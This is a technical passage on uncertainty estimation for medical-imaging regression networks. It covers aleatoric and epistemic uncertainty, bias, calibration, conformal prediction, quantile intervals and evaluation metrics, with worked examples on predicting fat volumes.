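An experimenter can change the two kinds of uncertainty one at a time, though nobody can observe either directly. Adding random errors to the reference values makes the data noisier, which should raise only the aleatoric part. Removing training cases gives the networks less to learn from, which should raise mainly the epistemic part.

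In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues ran both tests on two image collections, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data and, separately, shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. An estimate passed only if it tracked its own kind of uncertainty and was unaffected by changes in the other. The second condition is needed because total uncertainty should rise in both tests, so it would meet the first condition whether it was called aleatoric or epistemic.

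No method met every condition. When the ensemble formula was applied to the class scores, shuffling the labels raised both the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Another method uses entropy, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread. Its aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and its epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus that average. With this method, the epistemic part stayed nearly constant as the labels became noisier, but the aleatoric part rose as the training set grew, although the noise had not changed. Overfitting may explain this rise, since a network that memorises a small training set becomes too confident. On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch met both conditions for the epistemic part but still failed for the aleatoric part.

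The same tests are easy to run on a network that predicts litres, where the noise test has an exact expected result. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 litres to the reference values should raise the average predicted variance by 0.04 litres squared.

The true epistemic uncertainty should rise slightly too, because noisier values determine the correct mean less precisely. Suppose the network in effect averages 100 similar scans, so the variance of that average is a hundredth of the noise variance. Doubling the noise from 0.2 to 0.4 litres raises the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.16 and the variance of the average from 0.0004 to 0.0016. Both quadruple, so a correlation between them could be mistaken for a failure to separate the parts. Nearly all of the increase in total variance is noise (0.12 of 0.1212).

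### Systematic errors that look like noise

The NLL trains the variance output to match the squared error, whatever caused the error. Let $f(x)$ be the correct mean for scans like $x$ and $\sigma_0^2(x)$ the true noise variance. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\big] = \sigma_0^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term is the squared bias, or systematic error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 litres, but every network in the ensemble underestimates visceral fat by 0.3 litres in people with a certain build. Well-trained variance outputs would predict a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for these people. Nine tenths of the "aleatoric" part would then be error that a better model could remove. The disagreement between networks would be close to zero because they all make the same mistake.

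Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman make this argument in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper whose subtitle calls epistemic uncertainty estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete". They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data from a curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise at one end and changes slowly with a lot of noise at the other. At the oscillating end, the ensemble missed the curve and predicted far too much noise, and its members disagreed little. They attribute this to regularisation, which can keep a network from fitting a curve that it could represent, so a larger network may still have the problem.

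The variance output can also be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on 1,000 points between 0 and 10, with noise that grew along the range, and tested them between 10 and 15. The noise kept growing there, but an ensemble of five networks predicted a constant variance. A single network predicted a growing variance, though it also had no training data in that range. Ensembles still separated the aleatoric and epistemic parts best overall in their experiments.

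### What disagreement measures in frequentist terms

In frequentist statistics, the uncertainty of a result is how much it would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with a new sample. For a deep ensemble, only the random seeds vary. Besides comparing the effects of seeds and training cases, Jain and Bates worked out how variation between samples relates to the usual Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty for classifiers. With two classes and a large training set, that measure is approximately

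$$\frac{v(x)}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $v(x)$ is the variance of the predicted probability over repeated samples and $p$ is the true probability. It shrinks in proportion to the number of training cases, as a measure of missing knowledge should. But it also depends on how noisy the labels are. For the same $v$, it is about five times as large at $p = 0.95$ as at $p = 0.5$. The variance of the means in regression has no such denominator, so results about classifiers may not carry over to measurements in litres.

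Jain and Bates proved that a bootstrap estimate, which retrains the networks on reweighted versions of the data, approaches the Bayesian measure as the training set grows. Their averages suggest that an ordinary deep ensemble captures about 88% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10's small photographs, but only about 51% on the skin lesions.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the true relation exactly, which removes one source of the bias that concerns Jiménez and colleagues. The two groups agree about what an ensemble measures but differ on how much its omissions matter. To measure the full variance on their artificial data, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 data sets. Every method they tested underestimated this variance, even ensembles trained on bootstrap samples. The shortfall would be larger if the comparison also included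 bias.

Small ensembles also cause a milder underestimate. On average, the variance of the means from $M$ networks is $(M-1)/M$ of what an unlimited number would give, or 80% with five networks and 90% with ten. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) also gives the sampling error of finite ensembles as one reason to doubt the aleatoric-epistemic split for classifiers.

### When the two parts rank cases alike

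If the aleatoric and epistemic parts measure different things, they should not rank all cases in nearly the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this in their benchmark of 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They trained each method with the same type of network and five random seeds, then evaluated it on 13 tasks. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution of predictions that the entropy formula can split into the two parts.

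On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. The two uncertainties could really be correlated if ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, so Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much correlation the ImageNet data would produce on their own. They measured the correlation between the networks' epistemic uncertainty and the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, and it was at most 0.45. They concluded that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

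De Jong and colleagues object that a valid method should produce correlated estimates when the true quantities correlate. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues measured the true correlation on image collections with several human labels per image. They defined the epistemic part as regret, a network's error beyond that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 labels each, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87.

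This weakens the CIFAR-10 evidence considerably, because 0.93 is not far above 0.87. The ImageNet gap, between 0.45 and 0.78, is harder to dismiss, although the two groups defined the true epistemic part differently. Mucsányi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only classifiers trained on large data sets, where little epistemic uncertainty may remain.

### A benchmark with a known split

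Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested regression directly in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, using data for which they could calculate both parts. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables but generated the target values by drawing a random function from a known family and adding known noise. They could then compute which functions remained plausible given the training data. Combining the 13 tables with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of missing data gave 312 tasks, on which they compared 17 methods.

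Under squared error, the true epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the plausible functions at the input plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction. If the plausible functions average 3.4 litres with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model predicts 3.7, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. An ensemble whose disagreement perfectly matched the spread of the plausible functions would still give only the first term, 0.01.

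The estimates were informative but far from exact. Their rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic part. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that current estimates omit bias.

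Wizgall and colleagues also measured how much more strongly the estimated aleatoric and epistemic parts correlate with each other than the true parts do. The table shows some of the results, where zero means that the estimated correlation matches the true one.

| Method | Correlation between the estimated parts | Excess over the truth, with the model's deviation | Excess over the truth, variance only |
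|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| The same ensemble with natural parameters | 0.53 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| A boosted-tree method (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The ensemble did much better here than the ImageNet results suggest. The natural-parameter outputs that Immer and colleagues recommend for stable training made its aleatoric and epistemic parts harder to separate. A low excess does not prove that the estimates are accurate, since two poor estimates can still have the right correlation with each other. The methods with the lowest excess were often not the most accurate.

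A rise in disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is also not enough to show that the two parts can be read separately. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the epistemic part to recognise red ones. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.968, but most red wines were so far from the training data that a simple distance measure did better. After they matched the red and white wines for distance from the training data, the ensemble had the highest AUROC of the 17 methods, but it was only 0.666. The two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates in the main benchmark fell to 0.534 and 0.547, barely better than guessing.

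These results are the most relevant to a network that predicts a volume, because they concern regression and the true split between the aleatoric and epistemic parts is known. However, they come from tabular data with synthetic targets, and an image network can be wrong in many more ways.

### Motion in brain scans

*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) shows why the split is difficult to interpret in real images. The study combined three existing programs for segmenting the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two programs use neural networks and one matches each scan to labelled examples. The programs had different designs and training data. For every voxel, the study computed the variance of the three probabilities, the entropy of their average, and the mutual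 information, the entropy-based measure that researchers usually call epistemic.

The programs were applied to scans of 100 healthy volunteers, who each lay still for one scan and nodded five or ten times during two others. Neuroradiologists who did not know which scan was which rated the image quality as good, medium or bad. All three measures rose as quality fell, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.36. The measures were clearly higher for bad scans than for medium ones, but the difference between medium and good scans was not significant.

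Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues decline to call any of these measures aleatoric or epistemic. Motion destroys information in a scan, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. It also makes the scan unlike the images used to build the programs, and each program may respond differently, so their disagreement rises. The disagreement may also include differences in where the programs draw the border of the hippocampus, which come from neither image noise nor a shortage of training data.

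The measures were still useful without being labelled aleatoric or epistemic. On three patient groups with manual outlines, a threshold on the entropy caught 91.7% of the segmentations that overlapped poorly with those outlines. But it flagged up to 35% of cases, and fewer than half of those were real failures. These figures are rough because there were 59 patients in total and each group had a separate threshold.

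### What an incomplete estimate is good for

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that bias makes a complete estimate impossible in general, but argues that the estimate can be trusted locally if the model is "epistemically calibrated", meaning that its distribution over possible answers is reliable. This condition is hard to verify because most medical collections have only one reference value per scan, which is enough to test the total uncertainty but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

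Another reply is that many uses need only a ranking. *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating both parts, notes that even badly scaled estimates often suffice for choosing which cases to label or send to an expert. How useful the ranking is can depend heavily on how the uncertainty is estimated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, ranked images by epistemic uncertainty about the most critical grades instead of all grades. With one method, this cut the error measure for the retained images from 0.436 to 0.285, but with Monte Carlo dropout it fell only from 0.425 to 0.419.

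*JUCAL* proposes comparing the sizes of the two parts over a whole data set. If the epistemic part dominates, collecting more labelled cases is more promising, and if the aleatoric part dominates, measuring more about each case is. This comparison is much less reliable than a ranking, because halving every epistemic estimate can reverse it. Systematic errors also bias it by inflating the aleatoric part, which makes a new type of scan look more useful than it is.

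Paplhám and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that separating the two parts better would automatically lead to better decisions. They proved that total uncertainty is the right score for setting aside cases with large errors, and that the epistemic part is the right score for finding errors that a better model could avoid. But when they used the true regret, meaning the avoidable part of the error, to choose which images to label next, the results on seven image collections were typically close to or worse than choosing at random. It did help in estimating ages from photographs, though simpler scores generally did better there too. A new label is valuable if it improves the network's predictions for many future cases, but the network can be very wrong about an image that resembles almost no others, and labelling that image may improve few other predictions.

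They also tested whether combining separate estimates was better than using one. On most of the collections, ranking images by the true total or by the true regret gave such similar orders that the split could hardly matter. On the two collections where it clearly could, the best combination came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal result than the best single estimate.

### When to report the parts

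The total uncertainty is the right default for the error bar and the natural first choice for deciding which scans to check. The aleatoric and epistemic parts are worth reporting separately when someone will make a different decision because of them, although a direct experiment can often inform that decision better.

| Decision | What to use |
|---|---|
| How large the error of one measurement may be | The total variance |
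| Which scans to check by hand | The total, unless disagreement alone finds large errors better on held-out scans |
| Whether more patients of the same kind would help | The errors of networks trained on a quarter, a half and all of the data |
| Whether another type of scan would help | A small trial with and without it, for example a dedicated liver scan for liver fat |
| Whether a scan is unlike the training data | A detector tested on the kinds of unfamiliar scans that are likely to occur |

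A team that publishes both parts should first confirm that each part changes by roughly the right amount when the team adds noise to its own training set and when it removes data. It should also average the signed errors within groups, such as people of similar size. If the network underestimates one group by 0.3 litres on average, part of that group's predicted variance is bias. The names "average predicted variance" and "disagreement between networks" are safer than "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because they remain accurate even if the tests fail.

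## Turning variances into prediction intervals and checking them

To turn an ensemble's total variance into a usable error bar, we form an interval around each prediction, measure what fraction of these intervals contain the reference value on held-out cases, correct their width, and measure the coverage again on fresh cases.

Calibration (correcting the width of the intervals) and the final test each need their own data. With reference values for 10,000 people, a reasonable division is 7,000 for training, 1,000 for deciding when to stop training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for the final test. All scans of one person should be in the same set. If the calibration cases were also used to choose the network, its errors on them would be slightly smaller than on new cases, and the corrected intervals would still be too narrow.

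### Coverage at several levels

Under the Gaussian assumption, the interval for one case is

$$\mu(x) \pm z\,\sigma(x),$$

where $z$ depends on the stated level and is 1.96 for 95%. The ensemble of five networks in the earlier example predicted 4.7 litres of visceral fat with a standard deviation of 0.265 litres.

Measuring coverage at several levels helps show what is wrong with a set of intervals. The table gives this person's interval at five levels and the coverage that two faults would produce over many cases. With the first fault, the errors are Gaussian but every predicted standard deviation should be 1.2 times as large. With the second, the standard deviations are correct but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has more errors very close to zero or very far from it than a Gaussian.

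| Stated level | $z$ | Interval (litres) | Coverage if $\sigma$ is too small | Coverage with Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | ± 0.18 | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 1.28 | ± 0.34 | 71.5% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 1.64 | ± 0.44 | 83.0% | 90.2% |
| 95% | 1.96 | ± 0.52 | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 2.58 | ± 0.68 | 96.8% | 97.4% |

When the standard deviations are too small, coverage is too low at every level, and multiplying them all by a single factor can correct it. When the errors have heavy tails, coverage is too high at the low levels and too low at the high ones, so no single factor can correct every level. Young and Keshav's biomass intervals had this pattern. Someone who checked only the 90% intervals would find nothing wrong in the Laplace case.

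Some of the difference between measured and nominal coverage is due to chance. With 1,000 held-out cases, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals will usually contain between about 93.6% and 96.4% of the true values, and with 100 cases, between about 91% and 99%.

Each measurement also needs its own check, and the stated coverage level applies to one measurement at a time. If a person has six measurements with independent errors, the 95% intervals all contain the true values only about 74% of the time.

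### Skewed errors

A symmetric interval can have the right coverage and still be misleading. If a network predicts 3% liver fat with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% interval runs from −0.9% to 6.9%, but fat content cannot be negative.

Suppose the true values for such scans start at 1% and have a long upper tail (an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation). The interval contains 94.8% of them, so the coverage check shows almost no error. But the other 5.2% all lie above the interval, and they belong to the people with the most liver fat. An interval with 2.5% of the values on each side would run from about 1.1% to 8.4% and be slightly shorter.

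Counting the measured values above the interval separately from those below it reveals this fault. One remedy is to train the network on the logarithm of liver fat, which keeps the interval above zero when it is converted back. Another is to predict the two ends of the interval directly.

### Correcting the width with one factor

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number $s$. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) call this $\sigma$ scaling in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*. They found that Monte Carlo dropout systematically underestimated the errors, and that $\sigma$ scaling reliably corrected the uncertainties on several medical data sets.

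To find the factor, we keep the predictions fixed and minimise the Gaussian NLL over the $n$ calibration cases. Leaving out the terms that do not depend on $s$, the average loss is

$$\log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This is the root mean square of the standardised residuals. If five calibration cases have standardised residuals of 0.4, −1.2, 2.0, −0.4 and 1.2, their squares average 1.44, so $s = 1.2$. A real calibration set should be far larger. The corrected standard deviation for our example is 0.318 litres, and the 95% interval becomes 4.7 ± 0.62 litres, or 4.08 to 5.32. The correction does not change the predicted volume or its accuracy.

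Because the formula squares the residuals, a few extreme cases can distort $s$. Suppose 999 calibration cases have well-calibrated uncertainties and one person, perhaps with an unusual body shape, has an error of 20 predicted standard deviations. That error raises $s$ from 1.00 to 1.18 and widens every interval by 18%. The scans with the largest standardised residuals are therefore worth inspecting before accepting the factor.

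A single factor also cannot fix the variances if the small ones are too small and the large ones too large. Langner and colleagues saw something like the second problem, where the predicted uncertainties for larger people were higher than the errors justified. Goldberger's *Calibration of A Regression Network Based on the Predictive Variance* replaces the single factor with a function of the predicted variance, so confident and uncertain predictions can receive different corrections. Estimating a more flexible correction well requires more calibration cases.

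### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a prediction interval by counting calibration cases, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. For a mean-variance network, it works as follows.

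1. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, compute the score $|y_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i$.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a stated level of $1-\alpha$, take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new scan, report $\mu(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 calibration cases and a level of 95%, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.3, the interval for our example is 4.7 ± 2.3 × 0.265, or ± 0.61 litres, almost the same as the ± 0.62 from the scaling factor. Dividing 2.3 by 1.96 gives 1.17, so conformal prediction with this score amounts to a scaling factor fitted to one level of coverage. A single extreme error hardly changes this factor, because the method selects a score by its rank.

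This rule works because, if the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This probability doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption or the quality of the network, but a bad network produces wide intervals.

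Under this rule, a finite 95% interval also requires at least 19 cases. With exactly 19, the interval uses the largest score. With 18, it would need the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

The standard deviation makes the intervals more useful. Using the plain error $|y-\mu|$ as the score also gives valid coverage, but the interval has the same width for everyone. In an example from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), such intervals contained too many of the values where the noise was low and too few where it was high. Dividing the errors by an estimate of their local size kept coverage near the stated 90% throughout. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) explains that the guarantee still holds after this division because the mean and the scale are both estimated only from the training set.

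### When predicted quantiles work better

A quantile is the value below which a given share of cases falls. A network can learn the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly and use them as the ends of a 95% interval, which need not be symmetric around the prediction. The training loss for a quantile $\tau$, called the pinball loss, is

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

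For $\tau = 0.975$, a reference value 0.1 litres above the predicted limit adds 39 times as much loss as one 0.1 litres below it. The average loss is lowest when 97.5% of the values are below the limit, because raising the limit slightly would then increase the loss from the values below it by as much as it reduced the loss from those above.

Predicted quantiles can be wrong on new cases too, so they need calibration. Conformalized quantile regression scores each calibration case by the distance from the reference value to the nearer limit, counted as negative if the value lies inside the interval. It then finds $\hat q$ by the same counting rule and moves both limits outward by that amount, or inward if $\hat q$ is negative. If the network predicts limits of 1.2% and 7.9% liver fat and $\hat q$ is 0.3 points, the interval becomes 0.9% to 8.2%.

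Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantiles where possible, because a standard deviation may not have a fixed relation to the limits of the interval. This matters most when errors are skewed, or when the tails are heavier for some scans than for others. But the network has to be trained for quantile levels chosen in advance, and extreme quantiles are estimated from few cases. Of 8,500 training scans, only about 210 lie above the 97.5% quantile. A team that already has a mean-variance ensemble with roughly symmetric errors has little reason to retrain it to predict quantiles.

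### What conformal prediction guarantees

The guarantee requires exchangeable cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence as exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely, which holds for a random sample from one population. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in \text{interval}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

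If no two scores are tied, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Exchangeability fails if, for example, a hospital calibrates on one scanner and then uses another.

The probability is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. A team has only one calibration set, so the long-run coverage it gets with that set may be above or below 95%. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of that coverage. With 99 calibration cases at the 95% level, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), so the long-run coverage will usually lie between about 90% and 98%. With 999 cases, the range shrinks to roughly 93.6% to 96.3%. They recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

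Coverage is an average over all kinds of patients. In this invented test set, a network's 95% intervals contain the true value for about 95% of the whole population, but their coverage is poor for very large people.

| Body size | People | Reference value inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| Very large | 100 | 80 | 80.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

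One in five of the very large people has a value outside the "95%" interval. If their errors are Gaussian, their intervals need to be about 1.5 times as wide.

The direct remedy is to find a separate $\hat q$ for each group from that group's calibration cases, so that the guarantee holds within each group. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) develops this approach and calls it equalized coverage. Each group must be large enough, because with 99 calibration cases a group's coverage has the same 90% to 98% uncertainty as above. Group membership must also be identifiable before the reference value is known, so groups can be defined by sex or body size but not by large prediction error. If nobody knows in advance which groups matter, *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) automatically searches the data for them and calibrates within each one.

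Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the inputs vary continuously, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee for every individual scan without further assumptions. Any method that guaranteed 95% coverage at every possible input, for every possible population, would have to return an infinitely long interval at least 95% of the time. Because an exact scan never occurs twice, the calibration data cannot rule out that people with a particular scan have completely different fat volumes from people with similar scans.

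### The test on fresh cases

The correction makes coverage on the calibration cases close to 95% by construction, so a separate test set is needed to check whether the intervals work. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, chance alone can move the test coverage by almost two percentage points in either direction.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a further check on the code. They pool the calibration and test cases, divide them at random many times, and recompute $\hat q$ and the coverage for each division. This is fast because the scores are computed only once. The average coverage should be very close to the stated level, and a clear deviation usually means a programming error. This check does not replace a test on patients from another hospital, because each division draws its calibration and test cases from the same pool.

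### The calibration curve and AUCE

A calibration curve plots the observed coverage $c(p)$ against the stated level $p$. Perfect intervals give a diagonal line. The area under the calibration error curve (AUCE) summarises the distance from that line:

$$\text{AUCE} = \int_0^1 |c(p)-p|\,dp.$$

The AUCE is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 for intervals that never contain the true value. If the errors are Gaussian and every standard deviation is $k$ times the correct one, the AUCE is $\left|\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k - \frac{1}{2}\right|$. It is therefore 0.058 when the standard deviations must be multiplied by 1.2 to be correct. Halving or doubling the correct standard deviations gives the same AUCE, 0.205, so one has to look at the curve to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

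Venkatesh and Thiagarajan (2019), in *Heteroscedastic Calibration of Uncertainty Estimators in Deep Learning*, used a coarser version that adds up the gaps at six levels from 10% to 99%. They used it to test a change to dropout training that puts the variance between passes into the Gaussian NLL, so that training compares this variance with the actual errors. The sum of the gaps fell on seven of eight tabular data sets, in one case from 1.543 to 0.076. On the eighth, it rose from 0.324 to 0.836, so even a method trained for calibration needs checking.

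They also cite earlier work showing that even random intervals can pass a calibration check after recalibration. A calibration curve can therefore look good even when the interval widths are unrelated to the scans or when coverage is poor in a subgroup.

### Width and likelihood

Average interval width is useful for comparing methods that have the same coverage, and narrower is better. If coverage differs, the comparison means little, because a method can produce narrower intervals by missing the true value more often. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend looking at a histogram of the widths. If all the widths are nearly equal, the network is not distinguishing easy scans from hard ones.

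Intervals that vary in width can still be wrong, so the next check is to measure coverage separately for narrow, medium and wide intervals. If the widths are random, the narrow intervals will contain too few values and the wide ones too many. Measuring coverage by sex, age or body size can also find the fault in the invented example above. Low coverage in a small group may be due to chance, and the lowest coverage among 20 groups of 50 people will look poor for that reason alone.

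The NLL is a good single number for choosing between models, but a worse NLL doesn't show whether the means or the variances got worse. No fixed value counts as good, and rare large errors can dominate it. In a test set of 1,000, one case with an error of 20 predicted standard deviations adds 0.2 to the average NLL.

### Rank correlation and sparsification

For choosing which scans to check by hand, the order of the predicted uncertainties matters more than their size. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well that order matches the order of the absolute errors. It gives the order of tiny errors as much weight as the order of large ones, although a reviewer cares mostly about the large ones.

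Sparsification is closer to what the reviewer does. It removes the most uncertain case, computes the average error of the rest, removes the next most uncertain, and so on. It then compares these averages with those from an ideal ordering, often called the oracle, which removes the cases with the largest actual errors first. In an invented example, five scans, listed from most to least uncertain, have errors of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 litres.

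| Scans removed | Average error left, by predicted uncertainty | Average error left, ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The second removal raised the average error because the network was more uncertain about a scan with an error of 0.1 litres than about one with an error of 0.3 litres. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two columns after dividing both by the starting error, so a perfect score is zero. Here the columns differ at only one step, by 0.067/0.200 = 0.33, and averaging over the five steps gives an AUSE of 0.067.

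Even a network that predicted the exact noise level of every scan would not reach an AUSE of zero, because individual errors are partly random. AUSE also does not measure whether the uncertainties have the right scale, so a network could have an excellent AUSE with intervals ten times too narrow.

Scaling cannot improve the ranking. Multiplying every standard deviation for visceral fat by 1.2 keeps the scans in the same order, so the rank correlation and AUSE do not change. The order can change only when different cases receive different corrections. A list that combines visceral fat and liver fat may change if each measurement has its own factor, and a list for one measurement may change if each patient group has its own. If the ranking within one measurement is poor, the team needs a better uncertainty estimate.

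### A comparison of the measures

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared AUSE, calibration error, NLL and Spearman's correlation on four artificial data sets with known true distributions. They trained an ensemble of five mean-variance networks and a second type of model that can predict several separate likely values. Each cell gives the ensemble's result, then the true distribution's. Lower is better throughout.

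| Data set | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 / 0.592 | 0.002 / 0.000 | −0.88 / −0.90 |
| Varying noise | 0.233 / 0.231 | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.11 / −0.15 |
| Two separate branches | 0.007 / 0.518 | 0.023 / 0.000 | 0.81 / −0.79 |
| Gap in the training data | 0.602 / 0.545 | 0.015 / 0.000 | 36.4 / −1.59 |

(Their calibration error uses squared gaps in the cumulative distribution, so the values are not comparable with AUCE.)

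On the data with constant noise, the true distribution has a poor AUSE because its variance is the same for every input and can't rank the errors. On the data with two branches, each input has two likely values, one above 0.5 and one below. The ensemble predicted the middle, where there are often no values, with a variance that grew with the distance between the branches. That variance ranked the errors almost perfectly, so the ensemble's AUSE was far better than the true distribution's, although the calibration error and NLL showed that the predicted distribution was wrong. In the gap, the ensemble's AUSE was only slightly worse than the ideal, but its NLL was enormous because its variances were too small for its errors.

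Of the four metrics, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend calibration error as the most stable and easiest to interpret, and AUSE and NLL for more specific purposes. They advise against Spearman's correlation because it approached zero as the test set grew. All four metrics stabilized once the test set had more than about 1,000 cases.

The advice on Spearman's correlation is based on doubtful numbers. On the data with varying noise, the true noise level should have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the errors, but the study reports 0.03. A correlation near zero is hard to reconcile with the AUSE on the same data, which shows that the noise level ranks the errors fairly well. A mistake in computing the ranks could explain the discrepancy. AUSE is still the better choice for review lists because it takes the size of the errors into account, but the study is weak evidence that rank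 correlation is useless.

### Quantile intervals for faster MRI

An MRI scan can be faster if the scanner records only part of the usual signal and a network reconstructs the image, but the network may blur a lesion or add a structure that isn't there. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) left the reconstruction network unchanged and trained two more networks with the pinball loss to predict a lower and an upper quantile for every pixel. They used 4,469 brain scans for training, 689 for calibration and 558 for testing, and 973, 50 and 99 knee scans for the same purposes.

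To calibrate the intervals, they multiplied the distance from the reconstructed value to each limit by one factor. This factor rose steadily from 1.31 for brain scans recorded at twice the normal speed to 1.87 at ten times the normal speed. The raw intervals were therefore too narrow at every speed, and more so for the faster scans, which are harder to reconstruct.

At four times the normal speed, the interval widths and the actual errors, both smoothed, had an average linear correlation of 0.91 for the brain and 0.80 for the knee. A simpler network that predicted the size of the error reached only 0.69 and 0.24. Rank correlations were lower, but quantiles still did better, with 0.76 against 0.63 for the brain.

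Calibration multiplied all the widths by one factor, which leaves both kinds of correlation unchanged. The small calibration set therefore can't have caused the simpler method's poor correlation on knees, although Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute it to that. The smaller training set and differences between knee and brain images are more likely causes.

The maps often highlighted lesions. In one healthy brain, the uncertainty for a scan at ten times the normal speed stayed below the highest value seen at four times, while two of three abnormal brains exceeded that value at six times. Giannakopoulos and colleagues suggest that a very fast first scan could show who needs a slower one. These are a few selected cases, so researchers still need to test the idea by counting missed lesions and unnecessary rescans.

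The study gives strong evidence that the interval widths increase with the errors, but much weaker evidence that the intervals have the right size. It does not report coverage on the test scans, and the intended coverage is unclear. The study sets $\alpha$ to 90%, but its calibration formula uses $\alpha$ for the share of pixels allowed outside the interval. The intended coverage is presumably 90%, but this would be an average over all pixels. If a lesion fills 1% of the image, all of its pixels could fall outside their intervals without changing that average much.

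## A worked case: body composition in UK Biobank

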